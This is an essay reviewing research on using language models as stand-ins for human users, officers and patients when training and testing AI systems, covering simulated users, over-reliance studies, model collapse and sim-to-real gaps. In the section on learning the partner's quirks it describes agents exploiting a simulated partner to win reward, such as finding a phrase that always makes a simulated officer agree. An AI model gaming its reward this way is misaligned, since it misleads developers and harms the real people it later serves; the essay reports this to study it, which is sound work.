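In the last experiment, the models moved around the grid step by step, and the researchers compared their paths by eye with those of ten people. The other hunter followed a script, so neither the people nor the models had a partner who responded to them. Justus and Baber list a direct comparison with human participants as future work, along with using the models to train other agents.

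### An assistant that practised on simulated users

The best evidence for using language models as training partners comes from an ordinary writing task. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) wanted an assistant that asks what a user means instead of writing a long draft based on a wrong guess. Standard training rewards each reply separately, and a confident draft tends to look more helpful than a question.

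Their method scores a reply by what happens afterwards. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal that the assistant can't see, such as an article the user has in mind. For each possible reply, the simulation continues the conversation for a few more turns and then calculates

reward = task success − length penalty + engagement,

where another language model rates the engagement. Suppose an immediate draft leads to a long series of corrections, with 0.4 for success, a penalty of 0.5 and 0.4 for engagement. Its reward is 0.3. A question that leads to a better draft in fewer words might get 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.2, so training makes the assistant more likely to ask it.

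Real users could not easily react to several alternative replies from the same point in a conversation, even if they worked for free, because someone who has seen the first reply can't forget it before reading the second. A simulated user can restart from that point as often as training requires.

The researchers then tested the assistant with 201 online workers. Each wrote a document with the trained assistant, the same model without this training, or the untrained model instructed to ask more questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the ordinary untrained model, and people spent 10.4% less time. Instructing the untrained model to ask more questions worked less well than training. One person said that version "asked me the same questions over and over", and it was slower to work with than the trained assistant, which was 15.6% faster.

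So training with simulated users carried over to real ones, at least for blog posts, stories and personal statements. Because the trial had no version trained with real users, it can't show how much less effective simulated users were for training. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini behaves like a person.

Results on a separate set of questions suggest what an unrealistic user might teach. The trained assistant asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the ordinary model, but it also failed to give a direct answer to 28% of the clear questions, up from about 10%. An officer with four minutes left would probably be impatient with an unnecessary question. The assistant would need to learn this, but a simulated user doesn't show that impatience.

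### Shoppers and their twins

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could copy particular people. Forty participants first filled in a long survey about their income, personality, shopping habits and daily routine. Each then did two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, such as finding a monitor for under $400 or an outfit for a summer wedding.

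The researchers turned each survey into a persona and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as that person's twin, do the same tasks on the real website. They collected 80 human sessions and 80 simulated ones.

| Average per session | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to Rufus | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommended products opened | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions clicked | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Characters typed to Rufus | 120 | 218 |
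| Satisfaction with the choice, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The twin chose the same product as the person it imitated in 1.3% of sessions. The headline score of 0.9 out of 1 measures only agreement on whether to buy. Every person bought something, so a program that always bought the first item it saw would have scored 1.

The twins and the people also took different steps. The researchers counted the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn one session into the other. If a person asks a question, opens a product and buys it, and the twin does the same but also reads a review and clicks a suggested question, that is two changes in five steps, or 0.4. The average difference was 0.89. The twins opened with similar requests but then browsed more thoroughly than people did.

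These figures need a human baseline, because shops stock thousands of monitors and the same person might pick a different one next week. Sun and colleagues do not report how closely two people's routes matched, or whether a twin was any closer to its own person than to a stranger. Without these comparisons, it is hard to say how much the long personal survey helped.

People and twins gave similar ratings for Rufus's helpfulness, coherence and trustworthiness. But people complained that Rufus had mistaken their gender or shown them too few products at once, while the twins rarely reported frustration. A company might be able to use the twins to estimate average ratings, but it would miss complaints that show what to fix. Sun and colleagues recommend using twins for early feedback and keeping people in the evaluation.

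### Training on ten million choices

Prompting relies on what a model learned from text. The alternative is to train the model on records of people's behavior. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, Binz and Schulz (2023) fine-tuned language models on data from psychology experiments. In two areas, the resulting models predicted people's decisions better than traditional cognitive models did.

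Two years later, they and a large group of colleagues published a much bigger version in Nature. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, which was trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) explains that the team started with Llama 3.1 70B and wrote out each participant's whole session as text. Centaur can predict choices by people outside its training data and in some tasks it was not trained on. Even a critical commentary, *Centaur*, accepts that the model beat existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

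Much of the criticism of Centaur is about whether it explains the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that no human produced. A developer who needs a stand-in for a person doesn't need a theory of the mind, but a model that has learned regularities without the reasons behind them may fail when the situation changes, as it does with each new version of the officer's program.

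Other objections matter more when a model stands in for a person. In a Science news article, O'Grady (2025) reported critics' complaints that Centaur could recall too many digits and had superhuman reaction times. A simulated officer with a perfect memory would never miss the second of two warnings, so a program tested on her would seem to need no reminders. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* covers later research suggesting that Centaur may have memorised patterns. Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions by publication.

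Musslick (2025) examines the proposal to use Centaur as a simulated participant for trying out experiments, which is closest to the use at issue here. Simulating a participant is harder than predicting a participant's choices because the model's errors can compound. To predict a person's twentieth choice, the model can use the nineteen that the person made, but when it simulates the person, it has to use nineteen choices that it generated itself.

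Smaller models now come close to Centaur at predicting people's choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested several on Psych-201, a newer collection of experiments that the researchers kept out of training. In one learning task, where guessing would give the person's actual choice a probability of 50%, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gave it about 55% before fine-tuning on human choices and about 62% afterwards. Centaur gave it 63%. Some of the remaining uncertainty probably comes from people being inconsistent, which no model can predict.

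Fine-tuning therefore helps, and it no longer requires a very large model. A developer could probably afford the computing needed to fine-tune a model to imitate staff officers, but would still have to find officers and record their choices.

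## The view that high-stakes systems need real people

Finding officers and recording their choices is only part of what the fourth view asks for. Its supporters want officers to work with the finished system before anyone relies on it, however good the stand-in has become. They reason as follows:

1. Stand-ins leave out some of the things people do.
2. A program that trains with a stand-in can exploit whatever is missing, and a test with a stand-in can hide it.
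3. In high-stakes work, much of the harm comes from the missing behaviour.
4. Real people must therefore use a high-stakes system before anyone relies on it.

In an invented example, a program makes 1,000 recommendations, and 50 of them are wrong. A simulated officer catches 95% of the wrong ones and misses two or three. A real officer near the end of a night shift catches 70% and misses 15. About six times as many of the same program's errors get past the real officer, and a developer who tested it only with the simulated one would have had no warning.

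The example assumes that real officers catch fewer errors than simulated ones, which is what supporters of the view have to show.

### What stand-ins leave out

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) argues that simulated data works only to the extent that it represents reality accurately. Engineers can check a simulated missile against physics and test firings, but they have no comparable way to check a simulation of human decisions, because nobody understands well enough how people get from a situation to a decision.

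Critics of stand-ins point to fatigue, panic, lost trust, deference to rank and over-reliance on the machine. Over-reliance has the most evidence. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) defines it as accepting a language model's incorrect recommendations. Researchers can record reliance because it is something a person does, unlike trust, which is an attitude.

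In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues put 135 people through simulated drone strikes. Each person saw a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then had to recall the symbol on one of them. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the person could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

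Although the robot had told people it could be wrong, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where it disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%. Reversing at random equally often would have lowered it to about 46%, so the participants showed some judgment about when to give way. They had little else to go on, since the images passed quickly and nobody told them whether they had been right. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military targeting.

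Experts also over-rely on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A developer who told a language model to play a very experienced radiologist would probably not know, unless someone told them, that it should get more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

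*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce the problem and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more. The review also notes that people defer more when an answer is hard to check.

There is much less evidence on the other items in the critics' list. None of these experiments varied how tired people were or put a superior officer in the room.

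The best reply to the omission premise is that developers can add what is missing. For example, they could write a simulated officer who misses 30% of errors after midnight. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that ordinary language models simulate customers poorly because they are too patient, but a model built for the purpose can do better. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that its small simulator reacted to a customer-service agent almost as real customers did, while some of the most capable general models were among the least realistic.

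That works only for effects that somebody has noticed and measured, and the right number may change. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people over-rely more on automation that is always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varies. If that holds for officers, the 30% figure will become too low as the program improves.

### Learning the partner's quirks

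A program that earns points for success with a stand-in gets them whether or not the same behaviour would work with a person. It may find a phrase that always makes the simulated officer say yes. For this reason, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* rejects using a human clone to score agents that trained with one, since they could easily exploit the measure. It treats games with real players as the "gold standard".

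In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by training copies of one small language model as writing and chat assistants, changing only the simulated user that each copy practised with. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people had typed to chatbots. Two other language models scored each conversation, and training rewarded the assistant for high scores.

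The researchers then recruited 283 people for writing tasks. At each turn, a participant saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the fine-tuned user | Wins against the untrained assistant, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | Not applicable |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
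| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points but had no detectable benefit for real people. The first column would also be a misleading test. The two trained assistants scored almost the same there, at 88.5 and 88.7, but people who compared them directly chose the one trained with the fine-tuned user 57.3% of the time.

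On a benchmark built from real users' requests, assistants that practised with larger role-playing models did no better than those that practised with smaller ones. Larger models did produce better assistants when they were fine-tuned to simulate users. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person.

These results contrast with those of Wu and colleagues, whose assistant also trained with a role-playing model but did please real people on the same three kinds of writing task. The two teams started from different models and rewarded different things. Wu and colleagues' length penalty, for example, may have kept their assistant from learning habits that only a simulated user would tolerate. Training with simulated users can evidently work, but a high score with one is weak evidence that an assistant will please real people.

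*LOGIGEN* (2026) shows how exploitation develops during training. The researchers trained customer-service agents with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. The agent with the more predictable customer earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. When a different model, GPT-4.1, played the customer in the retail tasks, that agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, while its score with DeepSeek stayed high throughout. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned lower rewards in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held up and eventually passed the other agent's.

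A developer who watched only the DeepSeek score would have seen no reason to stop. But both customers were programs, so the experiment can't show how much either agent would have helped a person.

Supporters of simulation can answer that these problems can be fixed. More varied customers helped in one experiment, and fine-tuning on human conversations helped in the other. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes another system, UserRL, whose gains from training with simulated users held up in tests with people. This is a good answer for training, but the main evidence that these fixes worked comes from trying the results on people. The exploitation premise therefore gives a stronger reason to test with real people than to train with them.

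A cheaper check is to test the program with several simulated users that it never practised with. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, this would have identified the weaker assistant, which scored almost ten points lower than the other when tested with the fine-tuned user. *MIMESIS* (2026) did this with nine simulated users from different model families. It warns that all nine may share the same biases, and that nobody has tested whether its results carry over to people.

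### When both make the same mistake

Suppose the program that recommends tanker routes runs on the same language model that simulates the officer. The program reads a fuel table in pounds as if it were in kilograms. The simulated officer checks the table, makes the same mistake and accepts the route.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or built on the same base, and for more accurate models. Using another company's model as the stand-in for people should therefore help, but it may help less if the developer picks the most accurate model from each company.

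A different kind of AI may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised judging programs and found that both tended to make the same errors. Its researchers could not tell whether this came from shared training, an overly literal reading of the instructions or disagreement among the human raters whose marks they used as the standard.

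In the invented example, suppose 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations come from a misreading that the simulated officer shares, so he accepts all 20. If he still catches 95% of the other 30, he lets through 21 or 22, which is worse than the tired human. Whether the developer finds out depends on how the test is scored. If the simulator tracks fuel correctly, the tankers run short and the errors show up. If another language model judges whether the exchange went well, it may misread the table too, in which case the report will list one or two errors instead of 21 or 22.

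Shared error is most dangerous where a test has no independent answer key, as in triage and much of staff work. It seems less serious in training. Suh and colleagues built their assistants and simulated users from the same model family, yet the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user still did better with people.

### Training on synthetic records again and again

A stand-in's omissions can also grow over successive versions. A developer might train a simulated officer on real records, use it to generate new ones, train the next version on those, and repeat the process. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a 2024 finding by Shumailov and colleagues that when generative models learn indiscriminately from model output, they lose rare events in the original data and their behaviour narrows, which researchers call model collapse.

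Chance alone can start this process by leaving rare behavior out of a sample. If one officer in a hundred phones the tanker crew before deciding, a sample of 100 decisions has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of including no such call, and then the next version has no example from which to learn the habit. A habit shared by one officer in ten is almost certain to appear in a sample of the same size. Rare reactions therefore disappear first, and they may matter most in a safety test.

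*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for data that follows a bell curve. After T generations in which synthetic data completely replaces real data, the expected gap between the model and the original population is at least

1 − exp(−T²d / (128πn)).

Here d is the effective number of dimensions in the data and n is the smallest sample size. A gap of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. If d is 10 and n is 100, the minimum gap is about 2% after ten generations and 92% after a hundred. Because T is squared, collapse can look harmless for a long time.

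The standard reply is to keep the real records and add synthetic ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that this reduces the problem, provided the share of real data stays high enough. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, even 1% real data changes the outcome.

*Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the earlier finding that real records can prevent decline over many generations, because the proof concerns the benefit of adding more data. Even when real records prevent that decline, a million synthetic exchanges may be no more useful than a thousand.

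A newer method verifies synthetic data before training on it. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a program generates many examples aimed at the current model's weaknesses, and a strong labeller supplies verified answers for a selection of them. The researchers then retrain the original base model on everything verified so far, so errors don't pass directly from one model to the next. This suits tasks whose answers a labeller can verify. Predicting what a tired officer would do next would need a labeller who is a tired officer or has studied many of them.

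Model collapse comes from repeatedly training models on model output, so it is a fairly weak argument against stand-ins in general. A developer who generates one batch of records from real ones, and keeps the originals, has not begun that cycle. The risk is greater for a stand-in that is used for years and learns from its own simulated exchanges because there is no budget to record more officers.

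### Where the harm comes from

The behaviour that stand-ins leave out may be important without causing most of the harm. In the invented example, all the harm begins with the program's 50 errors. If engineers used simulation to cut those to five, the tired officer would let through one or two. Even if the improvement made her complacent and she caught only 40%, three would get through, still far fewer than 15. Better engineering can therefore do more good than a better understanding of officers, at least while the program has many errors left to remove.

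People also vary widely in how much they over-rely on AI. Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds of their aircraft task, where participants could check the AI's advice against what they saw. They estimate that wrong advice led the cadets to make errors about 8% of the time, against 18% for the comparable members of the public. Military training may explain the difference, though the study can't prove it.

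Doctors in a real clinic may also be more careful than people in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received one, and it did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that the doctors were not simply copying the assessment. The result doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong, which is when over-reliance would matter.

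People can also cause harm by ignoring good advice. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. A calm simulated crew would probably have accepted it, so a test with one would have made the ship seem safe.

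It is hard to say how common such rejections are. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. They analysed 516 trials, about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include many cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

These results support a modest version of the harm premise. Whether an error does damage can depend on how people respond to the advice, and their responses vary too much between groups and settings for a developer to guess safely.

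### The safety case for simulation

Tests with real people have their own safety problems. Most obviously, an unfinished program can harm the people who try it. Developers should discover that a triage program confuses two blood types, for example, before they test it on real patients. Suh and colleagues list avoiding such harm as one advantage of simulated users.

Real trials are also too small to reveal rare failures. Bowers and colleagues had 60 people play four rounds each of their surveillance game, or 240 rounds in all. If a program fails disastrously once in 1,000 rounds, a trial of that size has a 21% chance of revealing the failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 rounds, which a simulator can run overnight. But a simulator can reveal only the failures that can occur with the people it simulates.

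Even the gap in the officer example would be hard to detect. Telling 70% from 95% takes just over 30 cases in each group, as with the mission success rates earlier, but here only wrong recommendations count as cases. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, each group has to work through more than 600 recommendations.

Researchers can shorten the trial by planting errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did when they made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. But a program that is wrong 30% of the time differs from the one officers will use. If people relax when automation is nearly always right, as Lyell and Coiera found, a trial full of planted errors will overstate how vigilant they are in everyday work.

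The biggest problem for the fourth view is that trials with real people can miss the same behaviour that stand-ins miss. Researchers can't ethically induce panic or, under rules like West Point's, recruit people who are badly short of sleep. A trial that follows such rules will mostly recruit rested, willing people, so a program that passes it still hasn't been tested with an officer at the end of a night shift. By the argument's own first premise, a few sessions with volunteers are not enough.

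One compromise is to test real people on simulated cases. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used synthetic breast-imaging cases, which reviewers had checked, to study how AI risk estimates swayed clinicians. No patient was at risk, and the researchers could choose which cases the clinicians saw. However, only 20 residents took part, and they read text descriptions instead of viewing scans. For testing over-reliance, this still seems a better use of a language model than having it play the clinician, because the uncertainty is about how clinicians react.

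Probasco and colleagues recommend something similar for military systems, spread over a longer period. Operators would begin with study and experiments in safe conditions, then gain practical experience and qualify for the specific system. Their unit would also need certification, which it would repeat often because its operating conditions keep changing, and it would log how well the system works in use. Some of the practice could take place in overnight exercises, which would include tired officers without researchers having to keep anyone awake.

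## Whether tests with simulated people predict results with real people

Overnight exercises take up officers' time, so a developer would rather use simulated officers if they gave the same results. People who think language models can stand in for humans expect the results to mostly match, while those who want real users in every high-stakes test expect simulations to make the program look better than it is. Researchers can check by running the same test with real and simulated people, and several teams have now done so with customers and patients.

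### The usual comparison

Researchers have real people work through a set of tasks with an AI system, then have language models playing people do the same tasks with the same system. They compare how often the tasks succeeded, how the two kinds of user behaved and how they rated the AI. If only the users differ, any difference in the results must come from them. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) describes a well-controlled version, in which 500 real visitors to a website and 500 simulated ones each go through ten rounds of browsing with the same recommendation system.

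When comparing real and simulated people, it is easy to change other conditions too. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations from 146 people with 1,856 from simulated users, all seeking help with tasks like planning a trip or choosing a gift. The people usually built up a plan step by step, while the simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once. The two groups' conversations were similarly useful. But the people talked to assistants from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. The people also had 79 different tasks, while the simulated users had 22. Some of the differences between the groups' conversations may come from the different assistants and tasks.

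"Predict" can also mean several things, including ranking programs correctly and estimating their success rates accurately. Suppose version A of the tanker program succeeds in 80% of missions with simulated officers and version B in 70%, while the rates with real officers are 60% and 50%. The simulation ranks the versions correctly but overestimates both success rates by 20 percentage points. A developer could still use it to choose the better version, but it would mislead a commander deciding whether to rely on A at all.

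### Customers who are too easy to serve

The largest comparison of simulated and real users is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses τ-bench, a standard test in which an AI agent handles requests to a shop or an airline. The customer gets a written goal, such as returning an air purifier. The agent looks up and changes orders, and a program then checks whether the final database is correct. Normally a language model simulates the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer instead, with three people on each of the 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

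It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful one.

The transcripts suggest why. GPT-4o was sometimes more forthcoming and accommodating than real people. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person gave only those and had to be prompted for everything else, so the return took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, also confirmed the order and refund method, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add bags to that booking. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

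To score how closely each simulator resembled people, the researchers built an index from six parts, each running from 0 to 100. Four parts cover behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives and when, how they handle uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. Each of these averages several measurements, and for each measurement

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) ÷ (M + H),

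where M is the simulator's figure and H is the people's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives 100 × 30.6 ÷ 64.3 ≈ 48. For very short messages the score is only 7.

The fifth part compares success rates. It sorts tasks into five bands of difficulty, takes the gap between simulated and human success in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. The sixth compares the ratings that the model and the people gave to the same conversations. The index is the unweighted average of all six parts. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

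A developer who wants to predict success rates should look at the fifth part and mostly ignore the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall because it wrote nothing like a customer. Yet its success rates differed from people's by an average of 8.1 points, exactly as much as two groups of people differed from each other, so a simulator can predict success rates well even if it doesn't write like a person. With 31 candidates, though, one or two would probably come this close by luck, and a developer would have had no reason to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet beforehand.

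GPT-5.1's ratings matched people's less closely. It rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by more than half the scale, and it also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again.

People also disagreed with the benchmark's check. In 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, the customer thought the task had succeeded. Some of these customers were presumably wrong because they couldn't see the database, but the benchmark also has known errors. A developer still has to decide whether the simulation should predict if users are satisfied or if the task was done correctly. For example, an officer may be happy with a plan that leaves a tanker short of fuel.

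To test whether a better prompt would fix this, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its overall score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human side of the comparison has a weakness too, because the paid participants were playing a part. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated customer cannot decline the goal set by the prompt. Neither group shows how often real customers give up and shop elsewhere, or how often officers quietly stop consulting the program.

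### The same test in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks, first changing only the model that played the customer. Over all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If a company updated its simulator, a nine-point difference like this could hide a five-point improvement to its agent that had taken months of work.

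They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with each person doing four. Simulated customers, played by GPT-4o, had succeeded 50% of the time on these tasks.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
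| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average closely matches only the first group's. The differences in success between countries could be chance, but the gap between the two American groups is too large for that. It also grew with age, to 19 points among people over 55, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group took part. The researchers recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so the gap may come from dialect or from other differences between the groups. Either way, a developer relying on the simulated average would have an estimate that was about right for some users and 11 points too high for others.

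Specifying the simulated customer's origin in the prompt didn't reliably narrow the gap. Adding an Indian name and city shrank the average gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but adding a Kenyan name and city widened it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

Seshadri and colleagues found one result that seems to contradict the Carnegie Mellon study. On the hardest tasks, simulation made the agent look worse than it was. The agent had never succeeded on these tasks with simulated customers, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On moderately difficult tasks, simulation made the agent look better than it was, with success rates of 60% in simulation and 39.0% with people.

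Much of this comes from how the researchers defined "hard". They ran each task five times with simulated customers and called it hardest if all five runs failed. Success rates with real people can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so simulation could only match or understate them on the hardest tasks, and only match or overstate them on tasks where all five runs succeeded. Even a perfect simulator would show some of this pattern. If the agent succeeds on a task 30% of the time with both real and simulated customers, the chance of five failures in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Some tasks like this will therefore end up in the hardest group even though the agent sometimes succeeds on them with real people.

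Averaging over all 18 tasks avoids most of the problem. On that average, the agent scored 50.0% with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans, so simulation overstated the agent's performance in this study too, though by less than in the other study. I would not put much weight on the hard-task result until someone sorts the tasks by a method that doesn't use the simulator being tested.

The failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. With simulated customers, the agent was at fault in 48.9% and the customer in 40%. With real people, the agent was at fault in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%, usually because the customer misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A team relying on the simulated failures would focus on fixing the agent's mistakes, but it would gain more by making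 the agent better at handling confused customers.

### Whether a more capable model makes a better stand-in

In the Carnegie Mellon index, newer models resembled people more closely in only one of the three big commercial families.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5-turbo: 62.1 | GPT-5.1: 73.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 66.0 | Claude Opus 4: 59.2 |
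| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 74.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 61.7 |

This makes sense if companies mainly train their models to be good assistants. A good assistant is clear, patient and thorough, and customers often aren't.

Training on the right human records seems to matter more than a model's general ability. For *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on about 88,000 real support chats from a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers from the company then compared pairs of conversations and picked the more realistic one in each. On a chess-style rating, conversations from a trained model with half a billion parameters scored 1103, almost the same as the 1111 for real conversations. GPT-4o-mini, a far larger model without this training, came last with 845.

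That is the most favourable recent result for simulated customers, but a trained classifier could still tell the small model's conversations from real ones 97.7% of the time, so they differed in ways that the volunteers missed. The small model also played both the customer and the support worker, so the experiment shows that the chats looked real but doesn't establish that a test with these customers would predict results with real ones.

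*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) comes closer to that. Its trained simulators read 909 real conversations about maths tutoring and writing, and rated the assistant after each turn. At every model size tested, their ratings tracked those of the people in the conversations better than untrained models' ratings did. The simulators only had to judge conversations that real people had already had, which is easier than deciding what to say next.

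Models trained specifically to imitate people can also fail. The Carnegie Mellon team tested four, and all scored below the best general models. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes work in which simulators trained on real conversations made assistants look substantially worse, and interprets this as a sign that the simulators expose real weaknesses. That may be right, but a simulator's mistakes can also make a test harder without making it more realistic, as when a simulated officer forgets what she wanted. The four models in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* also lowered the agent's success rate, and the researchers attributed this to the simulators' failure to follow instructions.

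### Patients who leave things out

The medical evidence is more worrying. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of everyday medical problems. Each person had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used their usual methods at home, mostly web searches. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients.

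| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The AI models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better at choosing what to do than people who didn't, and they were significantly worse at naming a condition.

Information was lost in both directions between the people and the models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people began by giving only part of the relevant information, and only seven of those added more symptoms later. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations. But only about a third of the models' suggestions were correct, and people were poor at telling which ones. Their final answers were hardly more accurate than the suggestions.

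Tests with simulated patients would have shown a developer who had seen only the 94.9% figure that something goes wrong in conversation. But they did not reveal the problem with the more important decision of whether to call an ambulance or stay at home.

Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients were 10 points better at choosing a course of action, real people were on average only about 3 points better with GPT-4o and 2 points better with Command R+. If the simulation were a good guide, real people would also have been about 10 points better. For naming conditions, none of the three models showed a detectable relationship between simulated and real results.

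This is partly because the simulated patients barely differed from one another. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people facing the same scenario made different choices. The extreme scores flatten the relationship between simulated and real results somewhat, so the figures of 2 and 3 points may understate how well the simulation predicts real results. But the extreme scores can't explain why the simulation had no value for predicting how well real people named conditions.

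The models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for the missing symptoms. The people were also healthy volunteers reading about someone else's headache. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would close the gap with real users, and they recommend testing with people before any public healthcare release.

### Choosing between agents

Ranking agents is easier than predicting their success rates, and simulation does it better. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started from 351 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on things like web apps, games and design files. Six simulators replaced the users and worked with nine agents. The researchers ranked the agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed, then compared that ranking with one from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

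They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Nine agents make 36 pairs, and the best simulator's score of 0.67 means it put about 30 of them in the right order. That is useful for a developer who wants to drop the weakest candidates early. The score may be slightly inflated, because the same language model judged satisfaction in both the real and the simulated sessions and could have had the same biases in both.

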